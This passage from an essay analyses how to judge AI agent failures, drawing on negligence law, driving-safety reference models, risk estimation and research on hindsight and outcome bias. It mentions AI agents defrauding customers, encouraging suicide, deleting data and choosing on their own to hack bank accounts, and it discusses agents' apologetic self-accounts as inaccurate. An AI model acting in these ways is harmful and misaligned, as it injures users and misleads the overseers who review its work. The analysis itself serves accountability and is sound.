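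Ramakrishnan calls his defence qualified because he sees two gaps in the present law. The first is that negligence rarely covers purely financial loss. If a developer's carelessness leads its sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty of care in such cases. The gap could also affect the migration case, where an owner who has lost business data may have to rely on a contract with the provider or developer.

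The second gap is that it is hard to prove what a developer did wrong inside a highly technical process. Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, juries should be allowed to find the developer negligent without further evidence. This makes sense for behaviour that would be a crime if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. It would be dangerous as a general rule, because it would let juries infer carelessness from a bad result. Version B would look like as much of a malfunction as version A to a juror looking at the ruined database, although the agent in B chose correctly.

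He also admits that no liability rule gives developers enough reason to prevent a disaster large enough to bankrupt them, and that the prospect of lawsuits discourages them from investigating their own systems. He therefore considers regulation in advance essential.

### California's AB 316 and the EU's new directive

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Yao sees the law as a rejection of the idea that an AI system's independence breaks the chain of human responsibility. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company sued over version B could not argue that its agent had decided by itself to skip the backup, but it could argue that an outage had only a 0.1% chance of happening.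 AB 316 therefore does not settle the dispute over how broadly to describe the harm.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

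A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is much stricter than reasonable foreseeability. Interpreting the equivalent defence in the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced in existence, provided it was accessible at the time. A manufacturer can't rely on what its own engineers knew, or argue that finding the defect would have cost more than it was worth.

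The relevant period also extends beyond the day of sale if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, as AI companies usually do through updates. A defect that nobody could discover at launch may become discoverable during this period. In a code review, for example, one model missed the bug that made Claude Code discard its reasoning, and a newer model caught it. Member states can also restrict or remove the defence under certain conditions.

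The directive would not help the owner in the migration case if the database belonged to a business. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for the loss of data used for professional purposes.

### What a postmortem should not borrow

Courts use negligence law to decide whether one person or company should compensate another. An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so courts judge the people and firms involved with it. In a postmortem, investigators can judge the agent itself in order to repair it, and some of the law's rules make no sense for that purpose.

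Proximate cause is the clearest example of a limit on liability that doesn't carry over to agent failure analysis. The crew of the *Wagon Mound* were careless to spill the oil, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the fire. The court needed to limit what their employer had to pay, but someone training the crew would have corrected them anyway. Similarly, an agent that carelessly deletes something needs the same correction whether the resulting loss is bizarre, ordinary, or nonexistent. The limits on duty don't carry over either, because a developer may owe nothing for a purely financial loss and still have good reason to fix the agent that caused it.

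Courts also see only the cases in which someone suffered harm, whereas a developer can correct the same mistake in runs that ended well.

Rules about who has to prove what can also mislead a developer. A court may presume that a company was careless if its logs are missing, which is fair to a victim who had no control over them. A developer who used the same presumption to train an agent would penalise actions without knowing whether they were wrong.

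Finally, courts hold people to the standard of a reasonable person even if they cannot meet it. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had acted to the best of his judgement, but the court held that this was no defence. The same standard works for identifying an agent's mistakes, but a developer also has to find out why the agent fell short. An agent that didn't know the status page existed and one that read the notice and ignored it would be equally negligent, but they need different training.

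## Estimating what a careful agent could have foreseen

A jury can decide what a reasonable person would have foreseen without quantifying it. Regulators of automated driving have tried to describe the careful driver in equations, because they have to approve a car before it has hurt anyone and engineers need an exact target to build to. Software agents have no agreed standard of this kind, but the problems that regulators and carmakers have run into are likely to recur with them.

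### The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway until it asks the driver to take over. The original version (2021) applied only up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Both versions prohibit the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

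The regulation makes parts of this phrase concrete. It names unplanned events that carmakers must treat as very likely, including roadworks, bad weather and a load falling from a truck. A carmaker therefore can't call a fallen load an unforeseeable shock, however rarely one lands in front of any particular car. The regulation also specifies when the system must avoid a slower car that cuts in front of it:

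time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Time to collision is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the system must avoid a collision when this time is more than about 1.2 seconds as the other car enters its lane. This requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

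For situations without a specific rule, the standard is what a competent and careful human driver could do to minimise the risk. An annex offers two computer models of such a driver as guidance. In the first, the driver ignores another car's normal wandering within its lane and reacts in fixed stages once the car moves beyond that.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sideways movement that the driver ignores | 0.375 m from the centre of the lane |
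| Time to evaluate the risk | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

At 60 km/h, this driver travels 19 metres between the first sign of danger and the start of braking. A collision counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids it. The human model is a minimum, because the regulation requires an automated system to avoid any collision it safely can, which may include some that a person could not prevent. Exponent's analysis of the Cruise collision lacked such a rule and switched between a person's reaction time and a computer's.

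The first model measures reactions more than foresight, because the driver does nothing until the other car has left its usual position. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading. It brakes gently when their paths might conflict and harder when a crash is imminent.

### Testing the models on real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a study of American drivers. In each one, a slower car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. Olleja and colleagues replaced the driver's recorded braking with a constant speed and let each model respond. Without any response, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash.

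| Compared with the human driver | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, and no crash followed | 4 | 0 |

When the first model braked, it braked a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human driver. It crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its delay is the same regardless of urgency. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier, and once braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model does not behave like the competent and careful driver it is meant to represent, and that the second seems overly careful.

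The sample favours the human drivers, since a near-crash is by definition a crash that the driver avoided. Another competent driver might have crashed in some of the same situations. But the bias is probably small, because the search that produced the sample returned 685 events and only three were crashes.

If the reference driver sets too low a standard, regulators may approve a system that crashes where careful people would not, and investigators will excuse those crashes as unpreventable. If the standard is too high, investigators will blame a system for collisions that no person could have avoided. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane and, two seconds later, swerves into the next one. A reference driver that brakes at the first drift avoids the collision, but a careful person would have seen no reason to brake.

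### Limits on what others may do

Regulation No. 157 concentrates on the automated car's response. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers what the car should expect of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of a pedestrian beside the road. The pedestrian could jump in front of the car at any moment, but drivers don't plan for that, and traffic would barely move if they did. The standard therefore sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider when designing a car's safety models.

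Developers still need numbers to define foreseeable behaviour. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving data and expressed this behaviour as limits on how other road users move. Guidance from IEEE (2024) covers how to choose such values and update them as a situation develops. Updates matter because a pedestrian already running towards the kerb is more likely to enter the road than one waiting at a bus stop.

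Investigators can use such a limit as a workable test. The event was a shock if the pedestrian moved faster than the limit; otherwise, the car should have been ready. But the result depends on how much of the data the limit covers. If it covers 99.9% of pedestrians, a fleet that passes a million a day will encounter about a thousand who exceed it. The standard also leaves out errors in the car's perception and prediction, as IEEE notes, so investigators have to judge those separately.

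### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo built its own reference driver to judge how well its cars respond when someone else creates the danger. It is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", and represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. The Robot Report explains that Waymo starts the clock when another road user's behaviour would begin to surprise the driver, and that no single response time suits every scenario. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the time depends on how quickly the conflict develops:

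response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Waymo fitted this line to data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road. The reference driver responds faster to an abrupt swerve, which has a short ramp-up time, than to a slow drift. Olleja and colleagues found no such adjustment for urgency in the UN models. Waymo can lower *a* to make the reference driver respond faster in every situation, which is much like choosing a higher percentile of human drivers. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds that NIEON can steer as well as brake, whereas the UN models only brake.

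To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated each one with its own software in place of one of the drivers (Scanlon, 2021). The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it prevented 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe.

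Waymo then tested NIEON on the same task in the 16 simulations where Waymo's software had still faced a conflict. *Benchmarking AV safety* (Waymo, 2022) reports that NIEON prevented 62.5% of these crashes, while the software prevented 75%. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, compared with 93% for the software.

The software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON, the ideal human model, prevented 10, which is weak evidence that the software is better. Waymo presents the study as a trial of the method. The method is limited as a test of foresight because NIEON takes over at the position and speed at which Waymo's car entered the conflict. If the car had been going too fast past a line of parked vans, NIEON would start at the same excessive speed. The comparison therefore tests the response to a danger but leaves out any earlier caution that would have avoided it.

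### Who chooses the reference

Waymo wrote its reference driver, set the driver's response times and ran the simulations. The first UN model came from Japan's association of car manufacturers. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't give the sources of its values. The companies that a standard will judge have had a large part in setting it, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

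A broader UN rule would leave more of the choice to manufacturers. UN News (2026) reports that the rule, which countries voted for in June, requires automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. It is not yet in force, but will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rule relies more on manufacturers' safety management, their documented case for safety, and monitoring on the road than on tests with fixed pass marks.

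Britain has proposed guidance to accompany the rule. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), each manufacturer would explain how it determined what a competent and careful driver would do, using either a reference driver or a list of behaviours. This flexibility is sensible because no single model covers every kind of road, but it also lets a manufacturer pick a reference that its cars already beat. Monitoring should eventually reveal when a reference is too weak, though only after some crashes.

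A developer that investigates its own software agent can also choose the reference the agent is compared with, and there are fewer checks on that choice. It can make the agent look good by comparing it with an older model, or careless by comparing it with an engineer who has much more time. The reference should be chosen, preferably by someone else, before the developer knows which failures it would excuse.

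### Counting past outages

Software agents do too many kinds of work for one equation to describe a careful agent. Investigators can instead estimate the risk that such an agent would have seen and compare it with the burden of a precaution, as in Hand's formula. The most obvious evidence is how often the event has happened before. If the provider in the migration case has a log of 8,000 earlier migrations, for example, investigators can count how many of them included the event.

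| Days | Migrations | Outages | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With announced maintenance | 400 | 8 | 2% | 0.9–3.9% |
| Without | 7,600 | 8 | 0.1% | 0.05–0.2% |
| All | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.1–0.3% |

This is how reviewers would reach the 2% for version A and the 0.1% for version B. The backup is worthwhile when the risk is above 1%, so the log clearly shows that it wasn't worthwhile for version B. The conclusion that it was worthwhile for version A is less certain than it looks, because even with 400 migrations there is a small chance that the true rate is below 1%.

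The table also shows that the choice of which past cases to compare against can change the verdict. If the log doesn't record which days had maintenance, reviewers have only the overall rate of 0.2% and will excuse the agent in version A. But if they keep narrowing the category, for example to maintenance on the same type of server on a Friday, they soon run out of cases.

Published reliability figures are a poor substitute for a log because they don't show how the downtime was distributed. A service that is up 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If all the downtime comes in a single outage, a one-hour migration has about a 0.1% chance of running into it. If it comes in some 500 one-minute outages, the chance is about 6%. The same figure can therefore support a verdict of either misjudgment or unforeseeable shock.

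Reviewers also have to leave the outage they are investigating out of the estimate. If the provider had completed 50 migrations without trouble before the one that failed, counting the failure gives an outage rate of 1 in 51, or about 2%. That matches the figure in version A, but half an hour before the outage, the agent would have found no outages in the log.

Events with no record are the hardest. After 300 migrations without an outage, reviewers can be about 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, since a 1% risk would produce such a run only 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). With fewer migrations, the answer depends on what they assume at the start. Laplace's rule of succession, a common choice, estimates the risk as

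(outages + 1) / (migrations + 2)

After 60 migrations without an outage, the formula that adds one to the outages and two to the migrations gives an estimated risk of 1/62, or 1.6%. Another standard formula adds a half to the outages and one to the migrations, which gives 0.8%. Skipping the backup counts as a misjudgment under the first estimate but not the second, and reviewers cannot tell from the data which estimate is right. They can look at other records, such as those from the first year of similar providers, but they then have to argue that the providers are similar.

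### Warnings the agent had or could have found

A base rate describes only a typical day, so the investigator also looks for warnings about the day in question. The search starts with the agent's context, which is the text available to the model, and then moves to warnings the agent could have found with one quick query. An agent that overlooked a warning in its context has little excuse. If the warning was elsewhere, the investigator has to show that a careful agent would have looked there.

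How much a warning matters depends on how much more often it appears before outages than at other times. In the log above, there was a maintenance notice before 8 of the 16 outages, or 50%, but before only 392 of the 7,984 migrations without one, or 4.9%. The notice is therefore about ten times as common before an outage. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds of an outage given the notice = 16/7,984 × 10.2 ≈ 0.02

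The risk of an outage on a maintenance day is about 2%. To raise the risk from 0.2% to 1%, a warning has to be at least five times as common before outages as on other days. Suppose customers complain about the provider on a forum before 60% of outages and on 40% of other days. The complaints are then only 1.5 times as common before outages, so they raise the risk to 0.3%.

Investigators who read only failed runs can't calculate how often a complaint is followed by an outage, because they don't see the complaints that were false alarms. They will find complaints before most of the outages, and those complaints will look like warnings that the agent ignored.

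Judging an agent by whether the information was "one cheap query away" can also be unfair, because after an outage everyone knows which query the agent should have made. If 200 pages had looked equally plausible beforehand, at a cost of 0.01 each, checking them all would have cost 2, twice as much as taking the backup. A fair test is whether someone writing a migration checklist beforehand would have included the page. They would have listed the provider's status page but not an engineer's personal blog, even if the blog happened to mention the fault.

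The investigator also needs the status page as it stood when the agent could have read it. Providers update these pages during and after an outage, so today's version may contain a warning that was not there at the time.

### Forecasts without the ending

Reviewers often have neither a long log nor a clear warning, and have to rely on judgement. They can ask people or models to read the trajectory up to the decision and estimate the risk. These forecasters must not know how the run ended, because knowing tends to raise their estimates. Even if the ending is hidden, a forecaster who is given a single migration will guess that it went wrong, so reviewers should mix it with many that went well. They should also ask about several possible problems, so that forecasters can't infer the outage from the question.

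The risk that forecasters estimate depends on what information they have. If an agent never opened the status page and the forecasters see only its trajectory, a good estimate is 0.2%, the risk given what the agent had read. If they can also query the agent's tools as they stood that day, they may find the notice and estimate 2%. The first estimate helps reviewers judge whether the agent used its information sensibly, and the second also accounts for what the agent could have learned.

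Models are inexpensive forecasters, but their training data may include the outcome. For example, a model trained on news from 2026 may have been trained on reports of San Francisco's power cut, which would make its estimate of that risk worthless. A model whose training data ended before the event avoids this problem if it can't search the live web. It also suits the principle of judging by the standard of the day, although its forecasts may be less accurate.

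People and models both find it difficult to tell a 0.1% risk from a 2% risk, and they get little feedback on rare events. Reviewers can score forecasters on earlier migrations, but they need many migrations to identify a bad forecaster. Even a run of 150 migrations without an outage is only about 18 times more likely if each migration has a 0.1% risk than if each has a 2% risk.

The way reviewers combine forecasts can determine whether they call a decision a misjudgment. Suppose two forecasters put the risk at 0.1% and a third puts it at 5%. Skipping the backup is a misjudgment if reviewers use the average, 1.7%, but correct if they use the median, 0.1%. The third forecaster may be careless or may have spotted something the others missed, so reviewers should ask for reasons before they combine the numbers. They should also decide in advance how to combine them.

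### Restarting other agents

If reviewers have a snapshot of the environment, they can use the replay technique to restart other capable agents at the point of the decision and count how many take the backup. They should also rerun the original agent from that point, because it may have chosen worse than it usually does.

This is the closest equivalent to a reference driver, but it measures what agents usually do, which is not always what they should do, as with the tugs that lacked radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. If 95 of 100 restarted agents skip the backup in version A, the mistake is common, but it would still cost their owners an average of 1 per migration.

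Agreement among agents is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train them on similar data and sometimes on one another's outputs. If the errors of n agents have an average correlation of r, together they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty agents with a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information as 1.9 independent agents. Reviewers who run the same model 20 times may learn a lot about its habits without learning much about whether those habits are sensible. Agreement can also be a poor indicator of skill, as Canale and Soulis found with GPT-6 Astra.

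Shared habits can make the reference too strict as well as too weak. Software engineers routinely advise backing up before a migration, and that advice appears many times in models' training data. Skipping the backup in version B saved 0.9 on average, but if every restarted agent takes one, reviewers may conclude that the original agent was careless. The restarted agents were too cautious, as the Fuzzy Safety Model is when it brakes for a car two lanes away.

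Agents restarted just before the backup decision inherit whatever the original agent had read, so their choices show how agents handle that information. Reviewers have to restart agents at the beginning of the job to find out whether they would have opened the status page. Reviewers should also use agents from around the date of the failure, not newer ones.

### Where the verdict flips

The restarted agents' choices show at most whether they judged the risk to be above or below 1%, and only if they considered it at all. The other three kinds of evidence can give a numerical estimate of the risk, and the verdict depends on whether that estimate is above or below 1%.

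| Estimated risk | Expected loss from skipping | Cost of a backup | Verdict on skipping | Difference between the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | Correct | 0.9 |
| 0.9% | 0.9 | 1 | Correct | 0.1 |
| 1.1% | 1.1 | 1 | Misjudgment | 0.1 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 | Misjudgment | 1 |

No method described here can reliably tell 0.9% from 1.1%, but the distinction matters little because at those risks the two choices differ by only 0.1 on average. A postmortem that records only "misjudgment" or "shock" gives a near-tie the same label as a clear mistake. Reviewers should also record the estimated risk, its range and the difference between the choices. If the range extends well to both sides of 1%, they should leave the verdict open.

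An agent can't leave its decision open in the same way. Suppose it can't tell whether it is in version A or version B and considers them equally likely. Its estimated risk is then the average of 2% and 0.1%, or 1.05%, so it should take the backup, though only just. Reviewers who later establish that the true risk was 0.1% would be wrong to criticise it for wasting 1.

The 1% threshold is itself an estimate, because it is the cost of the backup divided by the loss it would prevent. If the lost data were worth 50 instead of 100, the threshold would be 2% and version A would be borderline. If they were worth 1,000, the threshold would be 0.1% and version B would be borderline. Owners often don't know what their data are worth until they lose them, and by then they have reasons to name a high figure. A company can avoid some disputes over these figures by writing down the risk, the cost of the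 precaution and the possible loss before its agents start work, and giving the agents the same figures.

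## How knowing the outcome biases those who assign blame

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge it as if they didn't, so it helps if a company writes down the risk before its agents start work. Then nobody has to reconstruct it after a disaster.

Psychologists distinguish two forms of the problem. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it ended badly, even to someone who knows the correct probabilities. In version B of the migration case, a reviewer with hindsight bias would put the risk of an outage above 0.1%, while one with outcome bias would accept that figure and still call the agent careless for skipping the backup. Giving reviewers an accurate figure for the risk can correct hindsight bias but may not correct outcome bias.

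### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. One group did not learn the result. Each of four other groups read that a different outcome had happened. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four outcomes from the description. The group that did not learn the result put the probability of a British victory at 34%, while the group that read that the British had won put it at 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

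Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the increase was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess what uninformed students had answered, it was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original increase.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence said that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses." Students who had read that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, a reviewer who knows about an outage may think it obvious that the agent should have read the maintenance notice.

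It is unclear how much knowing the outcome would distort verdicts on rare events. In Fischhoff's data, learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it on average, and the largest increase was 3.5 times. If outages follow the same pattern, a reviewer would put the risk in version B at 0.2–0.35%. The verdict would still be correct, because a backup only becomes worthwhile at 1%. But a true risk of 0.6% would look like 1.2%, and the reviewer would wrongly blame the agent. If the bias instead adds a fixed number of percentage points, it could reverse the verdict on almost any rare shock. We cannot tell from the data which pattern holds for rare events, because even the least likely outcome was rated at 6% by people who had not been told what happened.

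Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a decision with the same structure as the migration case. Their 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, each heard a half-hour recording about a city's new drawbridge. Keeping an operator on duty all winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Under Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The rest heard the same witnesses at a trial after a flood and decided whether the city should have hired one.

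Of the planners, 24% would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so. The 33-point difference is very imprecise because there were so few participants, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 11 to 54 points. Part of the difference may also come from the trial setting, which encourages people to look for someone to blame.

### Outcome bias

Experimenters have to give people the probabilities to isolate outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described medical decisions to 20 students and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, decisions with good outcomes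 scored 0.70 higher than those with bad ones. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said they should not still showed the bias.

In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey used simple gambles, so the students had no reason to think the decision-maker knew more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students gave a man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 a score of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. A man who took the certain $200 got 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. The same bias may count against careful agents. In version A, taking the backup is the right choice, but it may look wasteful in the 98% of runs without an outage.

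### How well the findings hold up

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first of these outcome-bias experiments with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings. Replications of hindsight bias have had more mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists two failed replications of the 1975 paper and one successful one, which had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

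Reviews of many studies suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. It estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7–27% of people, depending on the task and the type of outcome information. The drawbridge result is larger, so it is probably a poor guide to the typical case. In most postmortems, hindsight is likely to matter mainly when the risk was close to the threshold.

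Hindsight bias does harm even if nobody gets the blame. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes it as a form of overconfidence in which the past seems free of surprises, which can leave people unprepared for the many still to come. A company that believes it could have predicted every past outage may spend too much on forecasting the next one and too little on ways to recover from it.

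### When the outcome is fair evidence

Reviewers shouldn't always ignore how a run ended. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is informative when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts handle outcomes haphazardly because they haven't systematically considered whether an outcome can be evidence of the earlier risk.

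In the provider's log of 8,000 migrations, a maintenance notice appeared before 5% of all migrations but before half of those that ended in an outage. A reviewer who learns of an outage but cannot see the old status page is therefore right to raise the probability that it carried a notice from 5% to 50%. Once the reviewer has the page as it stood that day, the outage is no longer evidence about whether there was a notice.

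### How people judge artificial agents

In the studies so far, people judged other people or institutions. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared judgments of humans and machines. Its 513 participants in the United States each read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

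Whether the robot, Jarvis, knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which is the opposite of ordinary outcome bias. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. The evidence for it is weak, because each version had only about 43 participants and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that after real harm, people look for a human who is "really" responsible and so excuse the machine.

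Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. British and American participants rated each party from 0 to 100. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and it chose hacking on its own, participants rated the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the result (68 to 38). When the user had ordered the hacking, the user got 87 for blame and the AI 47. It made little difference whether the AI chose only the method or the goal as well.

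In both papers, people blame a human more than a machine for the same harmful act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks, the person's blame rating was 94. The AI's rating for the same choice in the original roles was 74.

The findings are less consistent on whether people excuse a machine when they can blame a human instead. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results, ratings of the user fell but ratings of the AI barely changed. This counts against Stuart and Kneer's explanation of the inverse outcome effect, but it does not test the effect itself, because the hacking caused losses in every version of the story.

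If the inverse effect is real, knowing about a disaster could make reviewers either too harsh on an agent or too lenient, so a developer could not correct for this by reducing the blame by a fixed amount. Engineers who read whole trajectories may also judge differently from members of the public who read a paragraph.

### Language models as judges

The language models that judge failed runs also usually see how the runs ended. Experiments on people cannot establish whether a model has the same biases. It may well have them, because it learns from text by people who mostly wrote about failures after they happened. It may also err in the other direction by making excuses for the agent, as the weaker models did in the AutoTriage tests.

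A developer can measure how much the ending affects the judge's verdict. The developer makes two copies of a run up to the point where the agent skips the backup, then adds an outage to one and a smooth migration to the other. The judge assesses the decision in each copy in a separate session. If the risk is stated in both copies, any consistent difference between the verdicts is outcome bias. If it is stated in neither, the developer can also ask the judge to estimate the risk and see how much the outage raises the estimate, though some of that increase may be justified. With 1,000 pairs, the measured difference in the share of "misjudgment" verdicts would be accurate to within four or five percentage points.

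A developer can hide the outcome from a model by starting a new session and giving it a trajectory that stops before the outage, whereas Fischhoff's students could not forget the ending they had been told. In AgentRx, only the final judge would need the shortened trajectory, because the constraints do not depend on later events.

### An agent's account of its own failure

The PocketOS agent explained the deletion by describing both what it had done and what it had believed beforehand. Investigators can confirm its actions from the trajectory, but its earlier beliefs are much harder to check.

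An agent asked to explain an incident already has the outcome in its context, and the question usually implies that it made a mistake. Developers train models to give helpful answers, and an apology with a clear reason looks helpful. The harness may also have discarded the reasoning behind the action, as Claude Code's did for a time. In that case, the model has to infer its motives from its actions, as an outsider would.

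Even honest people often misremember what they used to believe. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

An agent can also be too hard on itself in an apology. After the outage in version B, it might well write that it should have taken a backup, although skipping it was the right choice. The same sentence would be true in version A. If the agent apologises the same way in both versions, investigators can't use the apology to tell them apart.

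Investigators can test how much the agent's explanation adds to the log by giving the log to a model that took no part in the run and asking it to explain the failure in the first person. If the two accounts match, the agent's account is little evidence of anything beyond the log. To learn what the agent believed, investigators could restore the run to just before the deletion and ask the agent several times what the volume contains and how sure it is. The agent would then answer without knowing the outcome, although the question might raise doubts the agent did not have during the original run.

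### Who gains from each verdict

Many of the people who label failures have a stake in the result. A developer facing a lawsuit benefits if the loss is labeled an unforeseeable shock or the deployer's fault. A deployer benefits if it is labeled agent error, because that supports a claim against the developer and draws attention away from the permissions the deployer granted. A tool provider can blame the agent or the customer who connected it, as Railway's chief executive did. Users would rather blame the agent than their own instructions. The engineers who retrain the agent have the best reason to want accurate labels, but they usually work for the developer.

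These parties can influence a verdict without lying. In one of Carro and Lagnado's studies, participants read about a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out, instead of a single AI system. When the user had only asked for money, this change reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, even though the user had acted the same way. A deployer might therefore benefit from describing the agent's components at length in a postmortem.

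In these studies, participants judged a developer about equally harshly whether it had found the danger and released the system anyway or had never run the tests. Skipping the tests may still help a developer in a court that relies on test records.

An outside reviewer has less at stake but still judges with knowledge of the outcome. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded that hindsight bias probably comes more from how people think than from what they want to believe. In earlier research that Kamin and Rachlinski review, rewarding people for unbiased answers did not reduce the bias. Hiding the outcome does not make a reviewer with a stake in it neutral, and an engineer asked to review a run in the week of a major outage can guess why.

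### Remedies

The easiest remedy, warning people about hindsight bias, does little. In one version of the drawbridge trial, the judge warned jurors about the bias and told them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not report smaller effects than other studies.

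Changing what reviewers see works better. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In half of the experiments, a farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers, and then either nothing happens or a flood kills three people. The table shows how much the flood raised participants' ratings, in standard deviations.

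| What participants saw | Negligence | Blame | Deserved punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| One ending, after making their own forecast | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both cases side by side | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| One ending, with the other described as a possibility | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending, with an expert's estimate of a 5% risk | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Making a forecast first had no statistically significant effect. A forecast made before the job is still a useful record of what people thought at the time, but it should not be the only safeguard.

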